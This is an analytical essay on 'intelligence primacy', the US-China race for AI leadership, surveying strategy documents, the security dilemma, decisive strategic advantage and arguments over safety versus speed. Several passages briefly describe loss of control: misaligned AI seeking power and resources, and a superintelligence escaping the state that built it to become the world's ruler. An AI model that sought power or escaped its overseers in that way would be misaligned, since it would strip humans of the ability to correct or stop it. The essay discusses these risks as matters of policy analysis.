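# Intelligence primacy in AI strategy and the incentive to accelerate unsafely

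## What primacy in AI means

Intelligence primacy is the aim of holding a commanding national lead in machine intelligence, in the belief that the leading country will have lasting power over its rivals. Most of the debate concerns the United States and China, and most advocates of primacy want the United States to lead.

AI primacy, dominance, supremacy and leadership have no standard definitions, and American writers and officials use the terms more or less interchangeably. "AI primacy" appears in the title of Foreign Affairs' *America Is Winning the Race for Global AI Primacy—for Now*. *The Real AI Race*, also in Foreign Affairs, cites other variants from 2025. President Donald Trump issued an executive order on America's "global AI dominance", Vice President JD Vance hoped American AI would remain the "gold standard", and the White House adviser David Sacks gave the need "to win the AI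 race" as a reason for selling advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

Writers on AI strategy define winning the race differently. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, the security analysts Kahl and Mitre quote Sacks as saying that if 80 percent of the world runs on American technology, that's winning. This test measures market share, and a country could pass it while a rival had better models or a better army. Carchidi and Soliman (2024), in *The Role of the Middle East in the US-China Race to AI*, complained that American policy had no explicit conception of AI supremacy. They defined it as a state's superior ability to manage the whole chain from basic research through mass-market products and military uses to the politics of AI across borders. This definition is so broad that it is hard to say who has supremacy. In *The Race to What?* (2026),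 the commentator Stefan Bauschard was still asking which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, and how long it would last.

Some of this vagueness comes from the idea of power itself. Daniels and Chang (2021), in *National Power After AI*, describe power as a state's relative ability to get what it wants in international affairs, and argue that no universal measure of it exists. In 1938 Japan had about half the population of the United States and a tenth of its national product, yet it built a navy that could challenge the American one. A lead in AI is easier to define than power. It is how far one state is ahead of its nearest rival, usually measured in months of model capability, though whether a lead is "commanding" is a matter of judgement.

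### Primacy, balance and deterrence

The word "primacy" comes from an older debate about American grand strategy. *Grand Strategy*, a survey of analysts' views and their implications for the US Navy, describes grand strategy as a state's overall plan for using all the elements of national power to reach its security goals abroad. Primacy is the strategy of staying so far ahead that no other state can mount a serious challenge.

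Primacy rests on a theory about what keeps the peace. *Disentangling Grand Strategy* (2018) divides the competing positions into two camps. One accepts hegemonic stability theory, which holds that international order is steadiest when a single state is much stronger than the rest. The other consists of balance-of-power realists, who expect states to resist domination and therefore to oppose any state that accumulates power. The Cato Institute's *Security Threats in Contemporary World Politics* summarises the logic of primacy as the idea that American commitments abroad project a "lopsided and stable balance of power" into the regions that matter most. Defense Priorities (2024), which favours a strategy of restraint, argues that the pursuit of primacy discourages allies from paying for their own defence and drives adversaries together.

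A state can also aim for much less: enough strength to deter an attack, which doesn't require being ahead of anyone. The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), thought it best for a state's invulnerability to be "mostly passive", protecting the state without helping it menace others. Bauschard takes roughly this view of AI. He thinks democracies should keep enough technological, economic and military capability to deter aggression, but that the case that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger is "more asserted than demonstrated". A country whose models are six months behind might still be able to deter an attack.

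The difference between deterrence and primacy matters because of the security dilemma. According to the Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* (2022), John Herz coined the term in 1950 for a situation in which one state's efforts to become safer make other states less safe, so they respond in kind. Jervis contrasts this with safety at home, where putting bars on the windows alarms only burglars. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade, whether or not British leaders intended it to.

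Jervis also found an example of this reasoning in a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. According to the memorandum, Britain would gain if only it built, and would be much worse off if only Russia did. If both built, they would waste their money but be no worse off otherwise. The memorandum concluded that building was better on balance, but it did not list the possibility that neither side would build.

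Restraint can fail even when everyone prefers it. Jervis illustrates this with Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters who cooperate all eat well, but any hunter who suspects that another will run off after a rabbit does better to chase a rabbit too. He argues that the severity of the dilemma depends most on how much a state would lose by holding back when the other side does not. A state that can survive being cheated has time to wait, while one that can't will arm at the first ambiguous sign.

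### Superintelligence and decisive advantage

Arguments for AI primacy rely on forecasts about machines that do not yet exist, or whose existence people dispute. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as people, but authors disagree about which people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses the most competent humans as the standard. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) has a stricter definition, which requires top human skill in every cognitive domain and the ability to pursue complex goals independently over long periods. These differences are one reason some researchers can say AGI has already arrived while others expect it in a decade.

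Superintelligence is AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice. In *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Adam Segal reports that it could come within three to five years if models keep improving predictably with size, data and computing power. He adds that it "is not a given". Strategists are most interested in one route to it, an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do better research. If that happens, a lead of a few months at the right moment could become enormous.

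The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the enormous version of primacy a decisive strategic advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined it as a superiority, technological and otherwise, large enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". Mateusz, writing at the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that people who favour racing seldom use Bostrom's phrase. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority", and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner of a "decisive economic and military advantage". Mateusz argues that these phrases mean much the same thing as Bostrom's.

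Primacy is a very high bar. Mateusz notes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still did not achieve its political aims. Iraq is the weakest example, since the invasion did remove the government. The bar also changes over time. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* observes that a technology able to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not suffice today, and that dominating may take much more than the ability to destroy. Several states already have that ability through nuclear weapons.

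Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum nevertheless think that any talk of an AI race needs the concept. They argue that a race must have a finish line, and that nobody speaks of a GDP race because no level of national income would end it. The only finish line they can find for AI is decisive advantage, since without it the losers could catch up later. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper in favour of an American lead, rejects the idea of a finish line and describes an ongoing contest for advantage. Two people can therefore both endorse primacy while one means a final victory and the other means a lead that has to be continually defended.

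The finish-line version of primacy makes the security dilemma about as severe as it can be. For Jervis, the worst consequence of being exploited is the loss of sovereignty, which a rival's decisive strategic advantage would threaten. A government that believes such an advantage is possible has a strong reason to race, and a rival that shares this belief has a strong reason to race too, or to strike before the race is over.

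The history of navies and railways has no precedent for loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and the operators cannot correct or stop them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the usual worry, which is that a system whose goals differ from its makers' may seek power and resources because these are useful for almost any goal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says the likelihood of this depends partly on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. On primacy, Rendall and colleagues write that a state with superintelligence might become the world's first ruler, but that the AI might take that place instead if it escapes the state's control.

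### Four things to lead in

A state can be ahead in AI in one respect and behind in another, which the phrase "the lead" obscures. The four kinds of lead that come up most often are having the best model, having the most computing power, using AI most widely across the economy, and putting it to work in the armed forces.

People who talk about a lead in AI usually mean a lead in models. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that the best American systems were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, though it called such estimates "necessarily uncertain".

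The gap in computing power looks far larger. Anthropic cites an analysis that expected the chips made by the Chinese firm Huawei in 2026 to have 4 percent of the total processing performance of those made by the American firm Nvidia. That compares the output of two companies, not everything that two countries have installed. Still, if computing power is the main ingredient of a good model, it is surprising that Chinese models are only months behind. Anthropic attributes this to talent, loopholes in American export controls, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has a stake in that explanation because it competes with the Chinese laboratories and wants the controls tightened. Whatever the explanation, the figures suggest that a huge advantage in chips need not produce a comparable one in models.

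The lead is most clearly split when primacy includes the use of AI across the economy. Kahl and Mitre judge that the United States is narrowly ahead in the push towards AGI, while China installs more industrial robots than any other country and is an early builder of "dark factories", plants that run day and night with nobody on the floor. Which country is winning depends on whether one expects the gains from AI to come mostly from a better model or from putting adequate models into many machines. Carchidi and Soliman quote Robin Li, the chief executive of the Chinese company Baidu, as calling models without applications worthless.

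It is less clear which country leads in military adoption. Kahl and Mitre think China has a structural advantage, because its government obliges civilian firms and the military to work together, whereas American security agencies buy slowly and lack early access to the newest models. But the United States can adopt AI quickly when it wants to. Carchidi and Soliman describe Raven Sentry, a system that Silicon Valley contractors built in 2020 to help American intelligence analysts predict attacks in Afghanistan. Within months it was about as accurate as human analysts and much faster.

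Kahl and Mitre's list also includes the contest to supply the rest of the world with AI, and Anthropic's adds political stability during the economic upheaval. Anthropic ranks model quality above everything else, but concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster and selling it more cheaply abroad. These lists may become outdated if Daniels and Chang are right that major inventions change what national power consists of. The internal combustion engine, for example, made oil much more important.

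### Conditional primacy and primacy at any cost

People who want a lead also differ over what they would give up for it. A state that pursues conditional primacy values its lead partly because it leaves time for safety work, and will give up some of that lead for safety when it has to. A state that pursues primacy at any cost rejects any safety measure that would slow it down while it leads.

Anthropic's paper is a clear case of the conditional kind. It calls for a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, partly because a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. Amodei had already told ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, that he worried about a race between an equally matched United States and China. In September 2026, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* went further, calling for slower gains in capability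 so that work on the risks can keep up. According to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026), however, he thinks the United States can slow down only to the extent that China won't catch up.

In the same article, Trump was asked whether he would support slowing AI development because of fears about safety and cybersecurity. He cited China and said, "Whoever wins AI wins." The slogan attaches no conditions to winning, though one shouldn't read a whole doctrine into it.

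Hardly anyone defends primacy at any cost under that name. The closest view in the academic literature is AGI Racing, a term used by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who argue against it. On this view, a state should avoid rules and voluntary limits that might slow its own frontier development, and should slow its competitors if it can. Their definition allows an exception when there are overwhelming reasons against doing so, so primacy at any cost is the extreme form of the view. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) contends that people in the West increasingly use the story of a race to justify "progress at all costs". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds a more mildly worded sentiment in both American parties, that any regulation must be calibrated not to hamper competition with China. It cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who asked the Senate in May 2025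 for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Taken literally, that is primacy at any cost, since it accepts only safety measures that cause no delay, but Altman may well have meant only that regulation should not slow companies much.

Conditional primacy differs in practice from primacy at any cost only for a state that has a long enough lead to absorb a delay and knows roughly how long that lead is. Suppose the leader is twelve months ahead and a proper safety test of its next model takes three months. A government committed to conditional primacy, which will slow down only as far as its rival can't catch up, runs the test and is still nine months ahead, while a government committed to primacy at any cost skips it. If the lead is only two months, running the test would put the rival ahead, so the first government has to skip it too.

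The critics' central claim is that pursuing primacy regardless of the risks destroys the conditions for keeping a lead. Those conditions are reliable control of the AI systems, protection from theft, no war or sabotage provoked by the lead, and accountable use at home. Three of them correspond to dangers that Mateusz lists in a race for decisive advantage, namely loss of control, a first strike by the rival, and the concentration of power in a few hands. Protection from theft is also necessary because anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, has the model. Accountable use differs from the other conditions because a government that answered to nobody might stay ahead of its rivals for a long time, but its citizens would lose what made the lead worth wanting. The critics' claim fails if a state can race as fast as possible and still meet these conditions,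 or if it can keep a worthwhile lead without them.

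## What official documents and strategists have said

Joe Biden and Donald Trump both made American leadership in AI official policy, but they differed over how safety relates to it. American strategy texts from 2021 to 2026 treat safety measures as a means of keeping the lead, as a limit on how the country may pursue it, and as an obstacle to it, sometimes in the same document.

### Safety as a way to go faster

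The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created through a 2018 defence bill, published its final report in March 2021. The commission's chairman was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, according to The Washington Times (2021). The commissioners wrote that "we must win the AI competition". They rated China as America's peer in many areas of AI and the leader in some applications, and took seriously its ambition to overtake the United States within a decade. The commission's leaders warned in their *Chair and Vice Chair Letter* that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era".

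In their letter, the commissioners presented responsible use of AI and victory in the technology competition as parts of one strategy, not as competing goals. The NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) had one chapter on the risks of autonomous weapons and another on establishing "justified confidence" in AI systems. The phrase reflects the reasoning that soldiers won't use a machine they don't trust and should trust it only if it has been tested.

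Biden made a version of this idea official on October 24, 2024, in the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, usually called NSM-25. Its first objective was that the United States "must lead the world's development of safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". Biden's officials described the ability to test AI systems as essential to preserving American leadership. They assigned the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute to test frontier models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They also wanted to judge American success partly by whether the country led in creating effective global norms, which it could fail to do even with the best models in the world.

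Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, explained the reasoning the same day in a speech, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024). He argued that "uncertainty breeds caution" because officials who doubt that a system is reliable are slower to experiment with it and adopt it. Safety work, he said, would therefore let the country "move faster". His example was the early railways, where safety standards allowed trains to run at higher speeds.

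The railway example supports a narrower claim than the one Sullivan made. Standards speed adoption when distrust holds users back, but a required three-month test delays a laboratory that could release its model today. NSM-25 avoided this conflict by making the tests voluntary, so a developer in a hurry could decline them.

Biden's policy included some real limits. Sullivan said a new framework would commit national security agencies to avoid uses of AI that depart from the nation's core values and to maintain appropriate human oversight of the systems. But he also worried that the American lead was "not guaranteed", and that a country with the best models could still lose to a rival that put its models to use sooner. This is a form of conditional primacy that assumes the conditions will rarely require giving up much advantage.

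### A Manhattan Project for AGI

On November 19, 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, issued its annual report. The first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The model was the secret American project that built the atomic bomb. The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, which would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task".

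The commissioners treated acquiring AGI as a procurement problem. Their recommendation dealt with money, contracts and national priority, and attached no safety conditions to any of them, even though loss of control is the central worry about AGI. This omission doesn't prove that they would have rejected such conditions.

The commission made a historical argument for hurrying. The EA Forum post *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes* quotes commissioner Jacob Helberg, who told Reuters that the first countries to exploit a period of rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish whether China was trying to be first to AGI, and critics at the time thought the commission's evidence on this point was thin.

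The recommendation was not binding, but it shows how respectable the idea of a race to AGI had become. In February 2025, Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* reported a broad desire in both parties to outcompete China, when neither Congress nor the new administration intended to regulate AI companies much.

### Dominance becomes policy

President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, on January 23, 2025, three days into his second term. The order committed the country to keeping and extending its "global AI dominance", for the sake of national security, a competitive economy and human flourishing.

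The order has no safety provision. The word "safe" appears in it once, in the title of the Biden executive order that Trump had just revoked. The only quality it calls for in AI systems is freedom from ideological bias and "engineered social agendas". Trump told his advisers to review everything that agencies had done under the Biden order and identify actions inconsistent with dominance or that might present obstacles to it. Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, as the law allowed. In principle, safety measures that helped the country to lead could stay, but the order did not require anyone to check whether removing a measure would be dangerous.

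The order also called for a plan, and the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. In a quotation at the front, Trump calls it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The introduction compares the contest to the space race and argues that winning matters because whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" (chips, models, applications and users) will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. David Sacks, who has defined winning as a matter of market share, was one of the three officials who signed it.

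The plan mostly describes regulation as "red tape". But the full text, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), also acknowledges that the inner workings of frontier systems "are poorly understood". Engineers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, so they struggle to predict what it will do next, which makes it difficult to use where lives are at stake. The plan therefore recommends a research programme, led by the Pentagon's advanced research agency, on interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model), methods of control, and resistance to deliberate attempts to make a model fail.

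According to the plan, this research will let the United States use AI systems "to their fullest potential" in high-stakes national security work. Sullivan had made nearly the same argument nine months earlier. The new administration thus still treated safety research as a way to lead in AI, but it viewed safety rules with suspicion. The difference matters because a laboratory can fund research on control and still release its next model on schedule, whether or not the research has succeeded.

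### Speed and control in 2026

The Pentagon's strategy is the most aggressive of the American texts. The Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Defense Department, set out its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in a memorandum of January 9, 2026. Its aim is "Military AI Dominance", and its first rule of conduct is headed "Speed Wins". Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

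Readers have generally taken "alignment" in that sentence to mean whether AI systems do what their operators intend. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reads it this way. The memorandum doesn't define the word, and in a document about bureaucratic delay it could also mean agreement between offices. The measures that follow favor speed on either reading. Hegseth wanted the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. He listed testing, evaluation and certification among the possible "blockers" to eliminate, and told officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" received authority to waive any requirement not written into law.

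This treats safety as an obstacle, about as openly as an official text ever does. In July the Navy adopted its own strategy, announced in *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (U.S. Navy, 2026). According to The Decoder, the strategy repeats the trade-off between slowness and imperfect alignment, and would put language models and AI agents on warships, where they would have to keep working with communications cut off. People ashore would then find it harder to notice or correct a fault.

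Even so, the Pentagon's pursuit of primacy has some limits. Its strategy concerns how quickly the armed forces adopt models that companies have already released, not how quickly companies should build more powerful ones, and the board has no authority over Congress's testing requirements. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* associates the strategy with "technological primacy", but the lead in question is in military use.

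Five months later Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced NSM-25. Its goal, "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries", is more ambitious than any in the Pentagon's strategy. It orders agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff "without delay". Yet it also covers control more fully than any earlier Trump text. It requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, and controllability as the ability to monitor what a system does and take corrective action.

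Those definitions come close to describing what loss of control would take away. The memorandum tells agencies to give priority to research on both properties and to draw up standard methods of testing. Testing had gone from being essential to American leadership in October 2024, to a possible blocker in January 2026, to a requirement again in June. (The January strategy remained in force, so officials in the Pentagon had to make sense of both.)

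NSPM-11 also bars suppliers from having the ability to disable, degrade or materially modify, without the government's knowledge and approval, an AI system that American forces depend on. The military's interest in this rule is understandable, but a company that discovered a dangerous fault in its model would need the government's approval to switch it off.

Commentators disagreed about whether the memorandum favoured speed or caution. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. EPIC, a privacy organisation, accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, considered the memorandum together with an executive order on AI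 security from the same week and saw a more cautious and "custodial" stance. They were comparing the memorandum with different documents. It favours speed compared with NSM-25, but is cautious compared with the order of January 2025, which did not mention control at all.

The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) followed on August 18. *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (Willrich, 2026) notes that it was the first White House document with that title since 1995. The strategy seeks "clear technological superiority" under the sea and in space but, surprisingly, only "competitive advantage" in military and other national security uses of AI. It doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps AI changes too quickly, and depends too much on private firms, for anyone to promise more. A single phrase is weak evidence, however, since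 the strategy also promises American "dominance" across its critical domains.

The strategy says that approaching or achieving AGI could bring "fundamentally new opportunities and threats". It recommends leading in the technology so that a breakthrough elsewhere doesn't catch the country by surprise, and it rules out halting technological progress. This motive is more defensive than aggressive, but it gives rivals little reassurance, because a country trying to avoid surprise will build the same data centres as one trying to dominate.

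The strategy leaves open the possibility of mutual restraint on AI. It accepts that "cooperative mutual restraint" can serve American interests in some areas, citing the old bans on chemical and germ warfare agents and on putting weapons of mass destruction into space. It does not include AI among these examples, but it calls for continuing assessments of where the United States should compete and where restraint would serve it better, and it does not exempt AI from them. The British army's 1903 memorandum on the Seistan railway did not list mutual restraint as an option.

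### China's idea of intelligence dominance

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), call war fought with AI "intelligentised" warfare (智能化战争). Chinese military writers describe it as the third stage of modern war, after mechanised and "informatised" war. An informatised force wins by gathering and sharing information over networks. In intelligentised warfare, machines also interpret the information and help to decide how to act on it. China's 2019 defence white paper said this kind of war was on the horizon, and in October 2022 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that China would speed up developing unmanned and intelligent combat capabilities.

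The aim in such a war is intelligence dominance (制智权). The Chinese term is modelled on the terms for command of the sea (制海权) and command of the air (制空权), replacing "sea" or "air" with the character for intelligence, in the sense of intellect. A force that has it perceives, decides and adapts faster than its opponent, and can disrupt the data and algorithms the opponent relies on. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the PLA, described this school of thought in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017). Some Chinese strategists expected combat eventually to become too fast for human minds to follow, so that commanders would have to leave more of it to machines. Kania also found that the PLA followed American military programmes closely.

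"Intelligence dominance" is much narrower than the AI primacy that American strategists want, although the two sound alike in English. It is local and temporary, like an air force's command of the air over one theatre during one campaign. The PLA might gain it in the Taiwan Strait even with China's best models a year behind America's, if its models were well integrated with its sensors and weapons. It is also a theorists' term, and much of the writing about it comes from military academies and the military press, so it is a poor guide to what commanders have adopted.

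The American and Chinese armed forces both seem mostly concerned with getting AI into use, which doesn't require AGI. *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs. China's Diffusion Model* (2026), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), describes how China turns civilian AI into military capability through state-directed projects, competitions and procurement, then spreads it through contracts and experiments. The Pentagon has to achieve the same spread without the kind of single political authority that commands China's military. It plans to have a few projects clear the obstacles, then compel other parts of the military to copy them. FPRI thinks the United States could leapfrog China this way by learning and replacing failed systems faster.

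### Beijing's aims

Whether China is racing to superintelligence is a separate question from whether it wants a modern army, and the evidence is mixed.

In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, set the goal of making the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, called for attention to the development of 通用人工智能. This is the usual Chinese term for AGI, but it can also mean the general-purpose AI that already exists. Chinese company leaders have been more explicit. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has called AGI his company's aim, and in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named artificial superintelligence as the ultimate goal.

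By contrast, the Chinese government has set its officials targets for the adoption of AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, with applications in science, industry, consumption, public services and government. In April 2025, Xi told a Politburo study session that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications. This fits China's lead in industrial robots and the contempt of Baidu's Robin Li for models without uses. It would be odd for a government to set such gradual targets if it expected the first country with superintelligence to gain a decisive advantage.

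Someone in Washington might reply that the targets look more telling than the ambitions only because outsiders can't see a secret programme.

The objection is partly fair, because public targets don't rule out a secret effort. But a secret effort at the frontier would need an enormous number of advanced chips, and chips are China's biggest shortage.

The chip shortage also weakens the evidence on the other side, because a government that can't buy enough chips to train the largest models has good reason to praise applications and might change its position once it can. The record up to 2025 therefore supports only the conclusion that Beijing wanted to be a leading AI power and gave priority to wide use, that some Chinese companies were aiming for AGI, and that no public document showed a state crash programme to reach superintelligence first.

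American officials have tended to describe Chinese aims more starkly. The White House's August 2026 strategy presents China's policy of military-civil fusion, which links civilian firms to military needs, as an attempt at "global technological dominance". That may be right about technology in general, but it isn't evidence of the race to superintelligence that the argument for a Manhattan Project depends on.

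### How the race story spread

Researchers were worried about talk of an AI race before most of these documents existed. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that such talk could raise the risk of conflict and encourage people to cut corners on safety, even if no race was under way. They thought the talk had some basis, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced ambitious goals.

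In Washington, people with a stake in the industry helped bring the claim that China is close behind into official reports. Schmidt chaired the 2021 commission after running Google. Helberg was advising the chief executive of Palantir, a software company that sells to the military, when he served on the commission that asked for a Manhattan Project. In March 2025, OpenAI cited competition with China in its proposals for the AI Action Plan and asked for relief from state AI laws. Two months later, Sam Altman asked the Senate for regulation that would not slow companies down. The claim about China can support requests for public money, lighter rules, or both.

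Self-interest is a reason to check an argument, but the argument may still be right. People in the industry also didn't all want the same thing. Schmidt, for example, later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which argued against a Manhattan Project for AGI.

Those who think the rivalry is real can also point to facts that don't depend on anyone's lobbying. Sullivan, who had no AI company to promote, said that rivals were using theft and espionage "again and again" and persistently trying to leapfrog American military and intelligence capabilities. He thought the United States had to deploy AI faster than its rivals but should also talk to them, and he described a May 2024 meeting of American and Chinese experts in Geneva as candid and constructive. His position shows that a government can believe in the rivalry and compete hard without giving up on talks or believing that the rivalry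 has a finish line.

Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), published in Shanghai within three weeks of NSPM-11, analyzes the memorandum and notes that Trump told the military and the intelligence community to speed up. NSPM-11 was written to reassure American soldiers that they will have the best tools, but people planning for the other side also read it, and the phrase "any and all adversaries" does not reassure them.

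### From documents to action

A strategy document is better evidence of what a government wants others to believe about its aims than of what it will do. Trump's advisers began reviewing Biden's AI policies in January 2025, but NSM-25 was not formally replaced until June 2026. The commission's proposal for a Manhattan Project had the most dramatic wording of these texts but no legal force.

The Action Plan recommended research on interpretability and control. But when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, summarised the plan for a House committee in January 2026, he reduced it to removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*. A three-point summary omits a lot, and agencies may have funded the safety research anyway, but an official who used the summary to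 set priorities would not have put control research first.

A country can also have a technology without gaining power from it. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* summarises a discussion in which participants thought that American strategy implicitly assumes a technological lead automatically becomes a military one. The Pentagon's impatience with its own procedures suggests that this assumption is wrong.

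Some of the most important details will not be public. NSPM-11 called for a classified annex within 90 days. It also gave intelligence and defence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI systems, to be published only "where appropriate". Those methods will determine whether a system can fail to qualify as "controllable" or whether officials will apply the term to any system they already plan to deploy.

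## The argument for seeking primacy

The case for AI primacy has five premises.

1. Advanced AI can give the leading state a decisive advantage over its rivals.
2. The advantage lasts, because states that fall behind can't catch up in time.
3. It matters greatly which state holds it.
4. Moving faster raises a state's chance of holding it.
5. The rival will not stop.

If all five premises are true, a state that slows down gives its rival lasting power and gets little in return. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should put the chance that all five are true at about one in three. Advocates can accept that figure, since a one-in-three chance of permanent domination by a hostile state is worth a lot of effort to avoid. The same reasoning would apply to a one-in-three chance of losing control of the AI systems.

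Leopold Aschenbrenner gives the fullest version of the argument in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, makes a calmer case in Foreign Affairs. He writes that AGI could amount to millions of brilliant minds working at machine speed on science, the economy and national security, and that America has "no time to spare" in making a global strategy. In his title, America is winning only "for now". Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues in *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI dominance should guide policy because new models are now "national security events".

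In the Wall Street Journal, Dario Amodei (2025) and a co-author urged the incoming Trump administration to establish "a historic advantage for the U.S. and the free world". By September 2026 Amodei's emphasis had changed, and he wanted American companies to slow down.

### How decisive the advantage would be

Aschenbrenner's main evidence is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition, which he credits with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, won the ground war in 100 hours. It had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks lost on the Iraqi side. Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that pace, a one-year lead would equal more than ten years of ordinary progress, so a lead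 of two or three years would match the coalition's.

By the same arithmetic, a two-month lead would be worth about two years of technology, which is much less than the coalition's lead. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could still be decisive if the intelligence explosion is fast enough. But the leader would then have to win with weapons it could use almost at once, such as superhuman hacking, small drone swarms and engineered diseases.

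China, unlike Iraq, also has nuclear weapons. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that to cancel nuclear deterrence, AI would have to let its owner either destroy a rival's whole arsenal in one strike or stop almost every bomb from reaching its target.

The strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions. A plan with a thousand independent steps, each 99.9 percent reliable, would work about 37 percent of the time. The rival could make the strike harder by adding decoys and cutting its command systems off from outside networks. Fearon thinks a perfect defence is even less likely, because a state could smuggle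 a bomb in, as criminals do with drugs, instead of sending it by missile.

Fearon's example is North Korea. Its economy is tiny compared with America's, yet the United States can't safely invade it and has failed to make it give up its nuclear weapons. He compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear states is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the outcome can outbid the side with the better army.

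Aschenbrenner anticipated some of Fearon's argument. He imagines sensors that find the quietest submarines, millions of mouse-sized drones that sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. For a lead of months, Fearon's argument is stronger than Aschenbrenner's, because drones and interceptors have to be built in factories, and a rival that sees the factories going up can adapt. Fearon is less convincing about a lead of many years, because he concedes that nobody can usefully define superintelligence in advance.

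Fearon's argument also applies only to states with nuclear weapons, and mainly when their vital interests are at stake. He accepts that AI could help a state take territory from a non-nuclear opponent, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. An advocate of primacy could therefore concede that it would not bring world domination and still have a serious case for seeking it.

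Another objection is that turning a model into military power takes a long time. Bauschard points out that before a better model can lead to better drones, someone has to source minerals, build factories, train engineers and organise units. Fearon adds that putting any new weapon into service involves thousands of small decisions by people who want different things. He suspects that the largest military gains will go to the state that uses AI to make its arms industry far more efficient, which depends more on its government and society than on its models.

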